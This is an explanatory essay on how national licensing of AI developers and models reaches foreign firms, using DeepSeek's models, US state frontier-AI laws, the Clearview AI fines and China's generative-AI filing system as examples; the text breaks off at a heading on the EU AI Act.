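# Foreign AI developers and imported models under national licensing of firms or models

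## How a foreign model enters a country and what the law can attach to

Under frontier AI licensing, a company needs a government's permission to build or sell the most capable AI models. Licensing comes in two designs. A company needs a *firm licence* to develop or supply frontier AI, and the licence places continuing duties on the company as a whole, as a banking licence does. A particular model needs a *model approval* before anyone may offer it on a market, whoever built it, just as a medicine needs approval before it can be sold.

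Firm licensing and model approval overlap a good deal for a domestic developer, because the regulator can inspect the same premises under either. They differ more when the developer is abroad. The *state of origin* is the country where the developer has its seat and trains its models, and the *importing state* is the country where people use them. A firm licence from the importing state applies to a company that may have no office, staff or money there, while a model approval applies to something that does enter the country, but only after training is over.

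No country has a complete licensing system for either AI developers or models. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on a developer that first makes a model available in the Union ("placing on the market"), but the developer needs no permission beforehand. China comes closer to approving models, since many public chatbots there must go through a security assessment and a filing before launch. Both laws have some features of a licence, so their treatment of foreign developers is useful evidence, even though neither law is a good test of licensing itself.

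### Making rules and enforcing them

International law separates a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. The classic statement is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. Turkey had prosecuted a French ship's officer over a collision with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law allows it, but it left states much freer to apply their own laws, at home, to events elsewhere. Later practice has narrowed that freedom, and a state that regulates conduct abroad now usually points to a real connection between itself and that conduct.

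One such connection is the *effects principle*, under which a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. The American case that made it famous, *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), concerned a Canadian company that had joined a cartel of foreign aluminium producers. Judge Learned Hand held that American competition law covered the cartel's agreements if its members intended to affect imports into the United States and did so, wherever they had made the agreements. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a version of the principle in its *Intel* judgment of 2017, for conduct whose effects in the Union are foreseeable, immediate and substantial.

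An *extraterritorial rule* for AI, one that attaches duties to people or acts outside the country that made it, can rest on the same reasoning. If a developer sells subscriptions to people in Germany, the effects there are foreseeable and fairly immediate, so Germany has a decent claim to regulate how the developer tests its model. The claim is weaker if the developer only publishes a model for download and someone else brings it into the country, and weaker still if the developer never releases the model. The reasoning is awkward for general-purpose models because they have effects nearly everywhere, so nearly every state could claim a say over the same training run.

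Licensing rules are hard to enforce against a developer based abroad. The importing state's inspectors cannot enter a foreign data centre without the other government's consent, and courts generally decline to collect another state's regulatory fines. The importing state must therefore rely on whatever the developer keeps in the country (a subsidiary, staff, bank accounts) and on its wish to go on selling there. A developer with a large local business has much more to lose than one with only users there, which may ignore the regulator's demands.

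### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is a good test case because its models reach foreign users by every available route while its operating company is in Hangzhou. It became widely known in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網, put the company's value at 615.5 billion yuan after a second funding round in 2026 that raised 105.5 billion. The investors it lists are mostly Chinese companies and funds, including Tencent, China Mobile and the battery maker CATL. Apart from state-level funds, few of them have votes, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, still manages the partnership through which they invested. A foreign regulator would therefore also have little leverage through the shareholders.

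DeepSeek supplies its models as a *hosted service* and as *weights*, the numerical parameters set by training. The hosted service runs the model on DeepSeek's servers, and people reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Because DeepSeek publishes the weights, its models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The current main model, V4.1-Flash, came out in both forms in September 2026. Its weights are on the repository Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*).

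DeepSeek followed with a minor update, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. A larger V4.1-Pro may be close. It was already in limited trial according to 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), an unconfirmed report of 8 November that relies on one developer's private tests. On 1 December DeepSeek still described V4.1-Flash as the model handling its large-scale user traffic, in that case on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to IT之家's *国产算力换挡提速*.

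DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would answer every API request for its older V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro arrives. Suppose that an importing state had approved only V4-Pro. Its businesses would have kept sending the same requests to the same address, but the answers would have come from a model that no regulator there had examined, and nothing would have crossed the border that a customs officer would recognise as an import. Licensing the firm works better on paper, because the duties still apply to the company when it changes models. Downloaded weights, by contrast, stay as they were on the day of the download, whatever the developer later fixes or withdraws.

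### Five routes into a country

An importing state's ability to control a foreign model depends heavily on how the model arrives. For each route, it helps to ask whether there is an *enforcement point*, an intermediary within the state's power that can stop the model from reaching users.

| Route | Example | Within the importing state's reach | Outside its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app or website | DeepSeek's chat app | App stores with a local business; internet access providers | The developer and its servers |
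| Developer's API | A local firm's software that sends requests to DeepSeek | The local firm; companies that process its payments | The developer and its servers; foreign firms that use the API and sell the results on |
| Domestic cloud hosting the weights | MWS Cloud in Russia | The cloud company, its data centre and its customer records | The developer, who may have no contract with the host |
| Direct download | V4.1-Flash on Hugging Face | Local users, if the state can find them; the repository, if it has a local presence | The developer; copies on repositories elsewhere |
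| Product with the model inside | Business software or a coding assistant | The local seller or importer; business and public buyers | The developer; a foreign maker who sells directly online |

The developer is in the right-hand column for every route, which is the basic difficulty for a firm licence. A model approval can work through the middle column, with an order to a local company not to carry an unapproved model.

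A state's control over a foreign model depends on where the model runs. When people use DeepSeek's app, website or API, the model stays on DeepSeek's servers, so the state can block the connection but can examine only the model's answers. It has much more control when a domestic company hosts the model. CNews' *В GPT Model Hub от MWS Cloud стала доступна DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) described how MWS Cloud, a Russian provider, added the October version of V4.1-Flash to its catalogue and processes requests on its own infrastructure in Russia. The Russian state can order MWS Cloud to keep logs, run tests or switch the model off without DeepSeek's involvement. In the United States, NVIDIA documents a July version of V4-Flash in its API catalogue. DeepSeek retired V4-Flash from its own API in September, but this doesn't affect copies that other companies run.

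The route also changes which legal complaint makes sense. Laura Caroli's *DeepSeek*, an early-2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how DeepSeek's R1 model had reached Europe. People could use DeepSeek's app or download the model, Microsoft offered it on its Azure cloud, and the German company Aleph Alpha had added DeepSeek models to its services for businesses. European privacy regulators were already acting against the app, and Caroli expected that a wider restriction under EU privacy law would apply to whoever provided access, including Microsoft. That conclusion seems hasty, because her main objection was that DeepSeek stored users' data in China under Chinese jurisdiction, and a cloud company that runs the weights on its own European servers need not send anything to China. An objection to the model itself could apply to every host. Caroli also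 cited tests by the security firm Enkrypt AI, which found R1 far more prone to harmful output than OpenAI's o1, and that tendency remains wherever the weights are run, unless the host adds its own filters. A regulator has to know whether it objects to the company, the service or the model before it can tell which routes a ban should cover.

Direct download is the hardest route to police, though people sometimes overstate the difficulty. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network. At one byte each, they fill about 552 gigabytes, far beyond the memory of an ordinary computer. Whoever runs the full model therefore probably owns or rents a server room, which a determined state can find. Small and compressed models are harder to police because they can run on ordinary computers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, concludes that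 rules aimed only at the largest cloud companies leave open-weight use ungoverned. Ansari also points out that the company that trains a model is often not the one that runs it for users. A licensing law that assumes one company does both will fit only the first two rows of the table.

Someone who buys a product with a model built in may not know which model it uses. DeepSeek names WorkBuddy and OpenCode as partners whose products support V4.1-Flash. An office that buys such a tool sees the tool's brand, and changing a setting can change the model underneath. The state can require a local seller to disclose the model, but it has less power over a foreign seller who takes payment online.

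### Estimating training compute

Any licensing law also has to define which models or companies are advanced enough to need permission. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain why this is hard for general-purpose models. A law on hiring software can refer to hiring, but general-purpose models share no particular use, so a law aimed at the model itself can refer to little beyond technical properties such as its size and the computing used to train it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues consider these properties poor proxies for harm, but lawmakers use them because they are easy to measure. Lawmakers usually choose *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

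A standard approximation gives the figure from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. For each token in training, each parameter takes part in about six operations. About two (a multiplication and an addition) occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameter. Only *active* parameters count, because DeepSeek's models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through a small part of the network.

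DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, a model with 37 billion active parameters that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). DeepSeek's technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) give the parameter and token counts for its later models.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
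|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The estimate in the last row assumes 16 billion active parameters per token, which is a judgement. V4.1-Flash activates 16 billion when it generates text but 8 billion when it processes a prompt, because most of the prompt skips the second half of the network. Training requires a prediction at every position, which needs both halves, so 16 billion is the sensible choice. Using 8 billion would halve the estimate.

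The formula covers only the main training run, known as pre-training. Some of the training it omits is minor. DeepSeek separately trained the part of V4.1-Flash that processes images, using about 47 billion pairs of images and text, which a rough count from the published sizes puts at around one per cent of the total. The later stages could matter more. For V4, DeepSeek took the pre-trained model and trained separate expert versions for fields such as mathematics and coding, partly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score), and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The figure of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Pro excludes these stages. It is three per cent below 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so the full total exceeds that level if the later stages took more than about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

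The formula also leaves out work done by other models. When a developer trains on the outputs of a stronger system, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing, the formula counts the tokens but not the computing that went into the system that wrote them. Computing at the time of use is not counted either. In Ansari's hypothetical case, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass would take perhaps 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. A given amount of computing also yields more capability each year. In DeepSeek's own internal tests, the base version of V4.1-Flash roughly matched that of V4-Pro, on less than half the estimated compute.

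An outside engineer can check an open-weight model's number of active parameters by inspecting the download, but the download doesn't reveal the number of training tokens. The regulator in an importing state has to take the developer's word for that figure. A local host may be no help. For example, NVIDIA's page for V4-Flash repeats DeepSeek's figure of more than 32 trillion tokens and lists the data collection method as "Undisclosed".

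## What a firm licence can demand of a developer abroad

A law that licenses companies can depend on facts about the company, such as where it is based, where it trains its models, whether it sells in the country, and how much it earns or spends, rather than on a count of training tokens that only the developer can confirm. Each such company fact is a *trigger*, because the duties begin once it is present. The choice of trigger determines which foreign laboratories need a licence.

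| Trigger | Foreign developers it catches | Foreign developers it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation in the country | None, except through a local subsidiary | Nearly all |
| Physical presence | Those with local offices, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in London | DeepSeek, in most countries |
| Training within the territory | Those that rent local data centres | Those that train at home |
| Doing business there | Those that sell subscriptions or API access to local customers | Those that only publish weights |
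| Worldwide revenue or spending | Large groups such as Alibaba, wherever they are | Small or unusually cheap developers |

Incorporation is easy to check, but a licence requirement based on it would miss most foreign developers. A requirement based on training within the territory could reach some of them, because developers don't always train at home. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips. A country that hosts such a data centre could require a licence for the training and send inspectors.

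A company's revenue and spending indicate its size and, roughly, how advanced its models are, but not whether it has any connection to the country. A law with only a revenue trigger would apply even to a Korean laboratory with no customers in the importing state, and the effects principle gives little support for that. A sensible law would require a local link as well as a minimum size.

### The case for regulating companies

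*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, makes the fullest argument for regulating the company. Ball is a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

They argue that compute thresholds go out of date. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding, although OpenAI almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train it. Legislators would also have to decide what counts as training, for instance whether to include failed runs, and developers could use any answer to stay just under the threshold.

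The case for licensing firms also rests on risks that don't come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a poorly guarded algorithmic secret, fail to vet new staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety body. It might keep a powerful model in-house and use it to trade on financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next. Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model, since the developer can report at regular intervals on everything it trains, stores or deploys.

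Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The wording isn't limited to American companies, so a Chinese or French developer that spent enough would count. But they don't discuss how an American regulator would supervise one, and they mention foreign states mainly as rivals and possible thieves of secrets. They do address the worry that a developer could split its budget among several subsidiaries. They reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as a single group, for instance with the common-control tests of banking law, but this works only if a court has power over some part of the group.

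The argument is therefore much weaker for foreign developers. Staff vetting, the storage of weights and in-house use all happen on the developer's premises abroad, so an importing state would have to ask DeepSeek, for example, for a written account of its internal security.

### The scope of three American laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on large AI developers, with nearly identical definitions. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Large ones must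 also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; risk plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Territorial limit | None in the text | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Only for the duty to file a disclosure statement |
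| Filing before deployment | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California statute, has no clause on territory, so a company in Hangzhou fits its definition of a developer as well as one in San Francisco. But California courts presume that a state law does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to. A judge would probably look for a link with California, such as customers there.

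The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is more explicit. It defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which covers published weights as well as paid services. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's owners, head office and any offices in the state, and the developer must also pay a share of the regulator's costs. This is closer to registration than to a firm licence, because the Act sets no safety standard that a company must meet before it can file. A company that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

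The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has almost the same filing rule. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring a yearly independent audit of large developers. The auditor must have access to whatever the work reasonably requires, so a foreign developer might have to let an outsider into its head office to do business in Illinois.

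Both filing rules leave unclear whether their penalties apply to companies that run imported weights. They impose daily penalties on "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, but neither defines "large frontier model". A broad reading could cover a cloud company in Chicago that runs a foreign model whose developer never filed. But only large frontier developers have a duty to file, so it is more natural to read the penalties as applying only to them.

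Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will deploy advanced models in those states. That is a fair prediction for American companies, but a foreign developer can more easily do without those customers, or serve them without filing the required forms.

### DeepSeek against the thresholds

DeepSeek currently falls below all the thresholds for which there are figures, though some of those figures are weak.

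| Threshold | DeepSeek | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations to train one model (all three states) | About 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro's main training run | Below, at about a tenth |
| More than $500 million in revenue last year, with affiliates (all three states) | About $7 million in 2025; affiliates' revenue unknown | Below on its own revenue |
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample) | Unknown; total costs of perhaps $177 million from January to July 2026 | Probably below |
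| At least $100 million of computing to train one model (an alternative Ball and Ramakrishnan mention) | Perhaps $16 million for V4-Pro's main run | Below |

The compute result is fairly reliable. The state laws also count later training stages, but these would have to use more than nine times as much computing as V4-Pro's main run for the total to reach 10²⁶. The $16 million estimate is rougher because it takes DeepSeek's own figure for the cost of training V3, about $5.6 million, and scales it up by the extra computing.

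The revenue figures come from unnamed sources. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July* put revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at 475 million yuan, or $70.7 million, roughly ten times the total for 2025. The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* also gives a net loss of about 715 million yuan, taken from the same report. The table's rough estimate of total costs is the sum of revenue and loss. It may leave out much of the spending on chips, which accountants spread over several years.

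A later report, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion*, sounds as if DeepSeek had crossed the $500 million line, but an annualised figure only projects the current pace over a full year. Even if DeepSeek had earned at that pace from the beginning of August to the end of December, its revenue for 2026 would come to about $487 million. On its own sales it would then first count as large in 2028, after a full year at the new rate, unless growth in the autumn was faster still. DeepSeek did not comment on the reports when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked about them for *What does DeepSeek's doubling annualized revenue mean for China’s AI commercialization?*

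Revenue from affiliates could change the answer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, the hedge fund that first financed the company. High-Flyer's revenue would count under all three laws because the two companies are under common control. High-Flyer doesn't publish its revenue, so a regulator abroad would have trouble finding it out. This may get easier because DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, and listed companies have to publish audited accounts.

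Lawmakers set the revenue threshold at its current level partly to placate the industry. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the sponsors of SB 53 raised it from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. DeepSeek would very probably have exceeded the lower figure in 2026. In New York, the revenue test replaced one based on computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The change favours laboratories that spend heavily before they earn much. They may still count as frontier developers, but the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large ones.

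### Clearview AI and the uncollected fines

Suppose that DeepSeek did cross both thresholds and ignored California. The attorney general could sue and might win a penalty of $1 million, but would then have to find assets in the United States to seize. A Chinese court is unlikely to enforce the penalty, and American courts are similarly reluctant to enforce foreign ones. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) the US Supreme Court distinguished laws that punish an offence against the public, which other countries' courts need not enforce, from laws that compensate an injured person. The model statute that most American states use for foreign money judgments still excludes fines and penalties.

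The American company Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from the web and sells police forces a tool that finds a person's other pictures from a single image of their face. It has no office in Europe, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the Union. Britain kept the same rule after leaving, and five regulators fined Clearview.

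| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued violations |

The four EU fines, including the French addition, total €95.7 million. There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. In response to the Dutch decision, the company said that it had no customers or place of business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

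Clearview appealed the British fine, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal held that the regulator had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's customers were foreign law-enforcement bodies whose work lay outside the regulation. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It held that a private company doesn't escape the law by selling to foreign governments, and it sent the case back for a decision on the rest of the appeal. Britain had taken more than three years to establish that its rules applied, and it had yet to collect the fine.

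The comparison with AI developers isn't exact, because Clearview had no European sales to protect. But the Dutch authority has said it is looking at whether it can hold Clearview's directors personally responsible, which would matter to any director who wants to travel to Europe. *Huntington* suggests another remedy. A foreign court is more willing to enforce an award that compensates a victim, so a licensing law could give injured users a right to sue. The New York and Illinois laws expressly do not create such a right, and California leaves its penalties to the attorney general.

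### Branches, subsidiaries and unprompted customers

Bank regulators try to avoid pursuing foreign companies across borders by making a foreign bank bring people and money into the country before it takes on customers. From January 2027, a 2024 EU directive will generally require a bank from outside the Union to open an authorised branch in any member state where it wants to take deposits or lend. A larger branch must set aside capital of at least 2.5 per cent of its liabilities, with a minimum of €10 million. American regulators require more of the biggest foreign banks. A bank with at least $50 billion in American assets outside its branches must put its American subsidiaries under a local holding company with its own capital.

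A *branch* is part of the foreign bank, so an order to the branch binds the whole company, even though most of the company is beyond the regulator's reach. A *subsidiary* is a separate company with its own directors and capital. The regulator can supervise it fully, but the parent is not normally liable for the subsidiary's debts.

A firm licence for AI could borrow either form. A local branch with a deposit of, say, €10 million would largely solve the Clearview problem, because the state could take a fine out of money it already controlled. A duty to name a local agent is lighter, but it leaves nothing to seize. A branch would do less for safety. Bank supervisors want loans and reserves in the country because those protect depositors, but an AI developer's unreleased models, training computers and security staff would stay in its home country, and the local office might have little more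 than a sales team.

Banking law also has an exception that would cause trouble for AI. Under the 2024 directive, a foreign bank needs no branch to serve a customer who approaches it "at its own exclusive initiative", which is called *reverse solicitation*. A German company can therefore keep an account in Singapore without the Singaporean bank having to open a branch in Germany. The exception does not apply if the bank, or someone acting for it, sought the customer out.

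Most people who use a foreign chatbot also sought it out themselves. They read about DeepSeek in the news, for example, and searched for it. If an AI licensing law copied the banking exception, nearly all of DeepSeek's foreign users would fall within it. The EU's securities regulator faced a similar problem with crypto-asset firms, and its guidelines treat online advertising and sponsorship as solicitation. An AI law would probably have to go further and also count prices in local currency or a listing in the country's app store. Even then, a developer that only publishes its weights would have no customers in the country to solicit.

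### Rivals abroad and relocation

Opponents of licensing can argue that if a state can collect penalties only from its own companies, a licence will burden only domestic developers, who will then lose business to overseas rivals or move abroad.

The relocation half of the objection depends on what triggers the licensing duty. A duty triggered by incorporation or training in the country gives a company a reason to leave, but one triggered by sales there applies wherever the company is based. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing* (2026) describes how spyware makers set up subsidiaries across borders to get round export controls. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, used one to reach the European market. Export controls restrict what may leave a country, so a vendor can avoid them by selling from another country. Moving does not avoid an importing state's controls, because they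 apply to what comes in. A frontier laboratory is also harder to move than a spyware company, since it needs enormous data centres and a supply of advanced chips.

An importing state without a frontier laboratory risks driving foreign developers away. Meta held back a multimodal version of its Llama model from the EU in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. If a country with a small market required a branch, an audit and a deposit, several companies might withhold their models.

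The complaint about unequal costs is harder to dismiss, because a domestic company that pays for a yearly audit is at a disadvantage if a foreign competitor ignores the law and keeps its users. Supporters of licensing can reply that the rules apply to everyone who sells in the country, that high thresholds spare small companies, and that publishing a risk plan costs little next to training a frontier model. Those are good answers about formal duties, but they don't help the domestic company. To stop the competitor's sales, the state needs an enforcement point as well as a licence.

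How much this matters depends partly on how close the foreign competitors are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in December 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Both estimates predate DeepSeek's V4 models, and the gap in a particular field, such as coding, can be smaller than the average across many tasks.

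On those numbers, a licensing process that delayed American releases by two months would shorten the American lead but not end it. The delay would also slow Chinese developers if much of their progress comes from training on American models' answers. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to train on Claude's answers. But Anthropic is a competitor of Alibaba, and nobody has shown how much of China's progress comes from such copying.

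A technical lead doesn't guarantee customers either. Global Times reported that DeepSeek raised its API prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5 in August 2026, yet in the last full week of September its V4.1-Flash was still the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. OpenRouter's users are a small and price-conscious part of the market, but many of them freely chose a model that is some way behind the best.

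The lag also limits what a firm licence can prevent. If a state keeps a dangerous capability off its market by controlling the leading companies, an open-weight model from abroad may offer something similar within a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based rules may not be enough once dangerous capabilities spread well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer for that case. They suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, which a country can do without foreign developers' cooperation.

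## Approval and supervision of imported models in China and the European Union

A state with little power over a foreign company can still try to decide which models people may use within its borders. China and the European Union have the two systems now in force that are closest to model approval, though only China's applies before a model is launched.

### China's filing system

China has regulated generative AI under a set of interim measures since 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or similar content for the public in mainland China. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a company that helps foreign businesses enter the Chinese market, explains that the measures also cover companies that offer a model only through an API. They generally do not cover internal research or tools for a company's own employees.

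Services must get clearance if they have "public opinion attributes" or a capacity for "social mobilisation". Regulators apply these terms broadly, beyond news sites and social networks. *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) lists a dictionary, an insurance company's assistant and a hospital's wellbeing app among the applications that went through the process in May and June 2026.

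A company that develops, fine-tunes or independently runs a model needs a *filing*, which the national internet regulator decides on. A product that just calls an already filed model needs only a *registration* with the regulator's local office. The table combines the June totals in Sabio's guides with later ones from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

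| End of month, 2026 | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| June | 988 | 598 |
| August | 1,112 | 731 |
| October | 1,245 | 955 |

These figures are not counts of models or companies, as ABC Color points out. One company can file several services, and hundreds of applications can use one filed model. Registrations rose by 60 per cent in four months and filings by 26 per cent, so a growing share of Chinese AI products depends on a model that the national regulator examined once, when another company filed it.

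The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, ordinarily means putting something on record. In practice, filing works as an approval, because a provider cannot lawfully open its service to the public until the regulator accepts the filing.

### What China tests

The applicant does most of the testing and hands in the results. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 set the pass marks, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document required these checks, among others:

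| What the applicant checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, inspected by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, inspected by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last check is meant to stop a model from passing the third by refusing almost everything. The applicant judges what is "acceptable" using a list of 31 risks. The first group covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and the others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

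None of these pass marks measures whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon, which regulators would need to know under most proposals for frontier licensing. China's system is good evidence that a large country can run an approval process for over a thousand services, but it provides little evidence about whether a regulator can judge dangerous capabilities, which are much harder to test with a bank of questions.

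The check on training data is a particular problem for imported weights. A Chinese company that downloads an American open-weight model can test the model's answers but has no access to its training data. Under the 2024 document, companies building on someone else's model were also to use one that had already been filed.

Approval seems to cover a named service more than a fixed set of weights. The Cyberspace Administration of China recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026, although developers often update their models. They may, however, file some new versions as new services. Approving the service avoids a new examination for every update, but the model people use may differ somewhat from the one that was tested.

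One small rule worth copying requires a product already on the market to display the name of its filed model and the filing number, either prominently or on its details page. An office that buys a writing tool can then find out which model it uses, whatever its brand.

### Foreign companies in China

A foreign developer cannot simply apply to Chinese regulators from abroad. Sabio advises foreign companies to choose a Chinese operating entity early, and warns that the filing can also affect where they host the model and how data flows. The 2023 measures also require foreign investment in these services to comply with China's general rules on such investment.

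Sabio could enter China much more easily with a product built on a Chinese model that already has a filing than with a foreign model. A foreign company can register such a product locally, normally without any review of how the model was trained. The Financial Times reported in November 2024 that a senior Chinese official had warned of a long and difficult process for foreign companies without a Chinese partner. Apple chose to work with one, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI for iPhones in China.

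Companies and governments on both sides keep the leading American models out of China. The Chinese state blocks the main American chatbots, and a model would have to pass its political content tests. OpenAI does not list China among the countries it serves, and in July 2024 it began cutting off API traffic from there. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies that are majority-owned from China, even if they operate elsewhere. An American laboratory that applied for approval would probably have to run its model on servers in China, and it would worry about theft of the weights. ChatGPT's absence therefore doesn't show how strict China would be with an American developer that sought approval.

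The measures have a separate rule, Article 20, for services supplied from abroad. If such a service breaks Chinese law, the Cyberspace Administration of China must notify "relevant bodies", which then take technical and other necessary measures against it. This means the regulator has the service blocked. Enforcement relies on China's domestic network operators, which will carry out the order, and doesn't depend on collecting a fine from the foreign company, so China avoids the trouble that European regulators had with Clearview.

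Enforcement also covers the shops and platforms where people find AI products. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a national campaign in 2025 whose targets included unfiled models. In Shanghai, officials directed 15 platforms, including the video site Bilibili and the shopping site Pinduoduo, to remove unfiled AI products and any advertisements and tutorials for them. By June the platforms had removed more than 820,000 items and over 2,700 AI agents, though these totals include other offences, such as unauthorised cloning of faces and voices.

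### Resold access

People in China can still reach American models through resellers. According to research from 2026, these intermediaries obtain access abroad and pass their customers' requests to the model through an address that works in China. Some resellers substitute a different model for the one they advertise.

Resold access shows that unapproved models still reach users in China, even though the country filters its internet more thoroughly than any democracy would. It doesn't show that the approval system has failed, because there is no reliable public estimate of how much resold access people buy. Most people use what is in the app store, and ABC Color puts the number of generative AI users in China at more than 700 million. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using some 25,000 fraudulent accounts, which would be a much larger case of unapproved access if true.

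The 2023 measures cover access through an API, so a reseller that serves the public in China is itself a provider, and Chinese officials have a local company or person to pursue. The American developer sees only the reseller's account, so it can't tell who is asking the questions, and any safety check that depends on knowing the customer fails.

China's measures cover only services for people in mainland China, so DeepSeek does not need to file to serve users in Europe. Separate draft rules cover the export of models from China.

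### Who the EU AI Act covers

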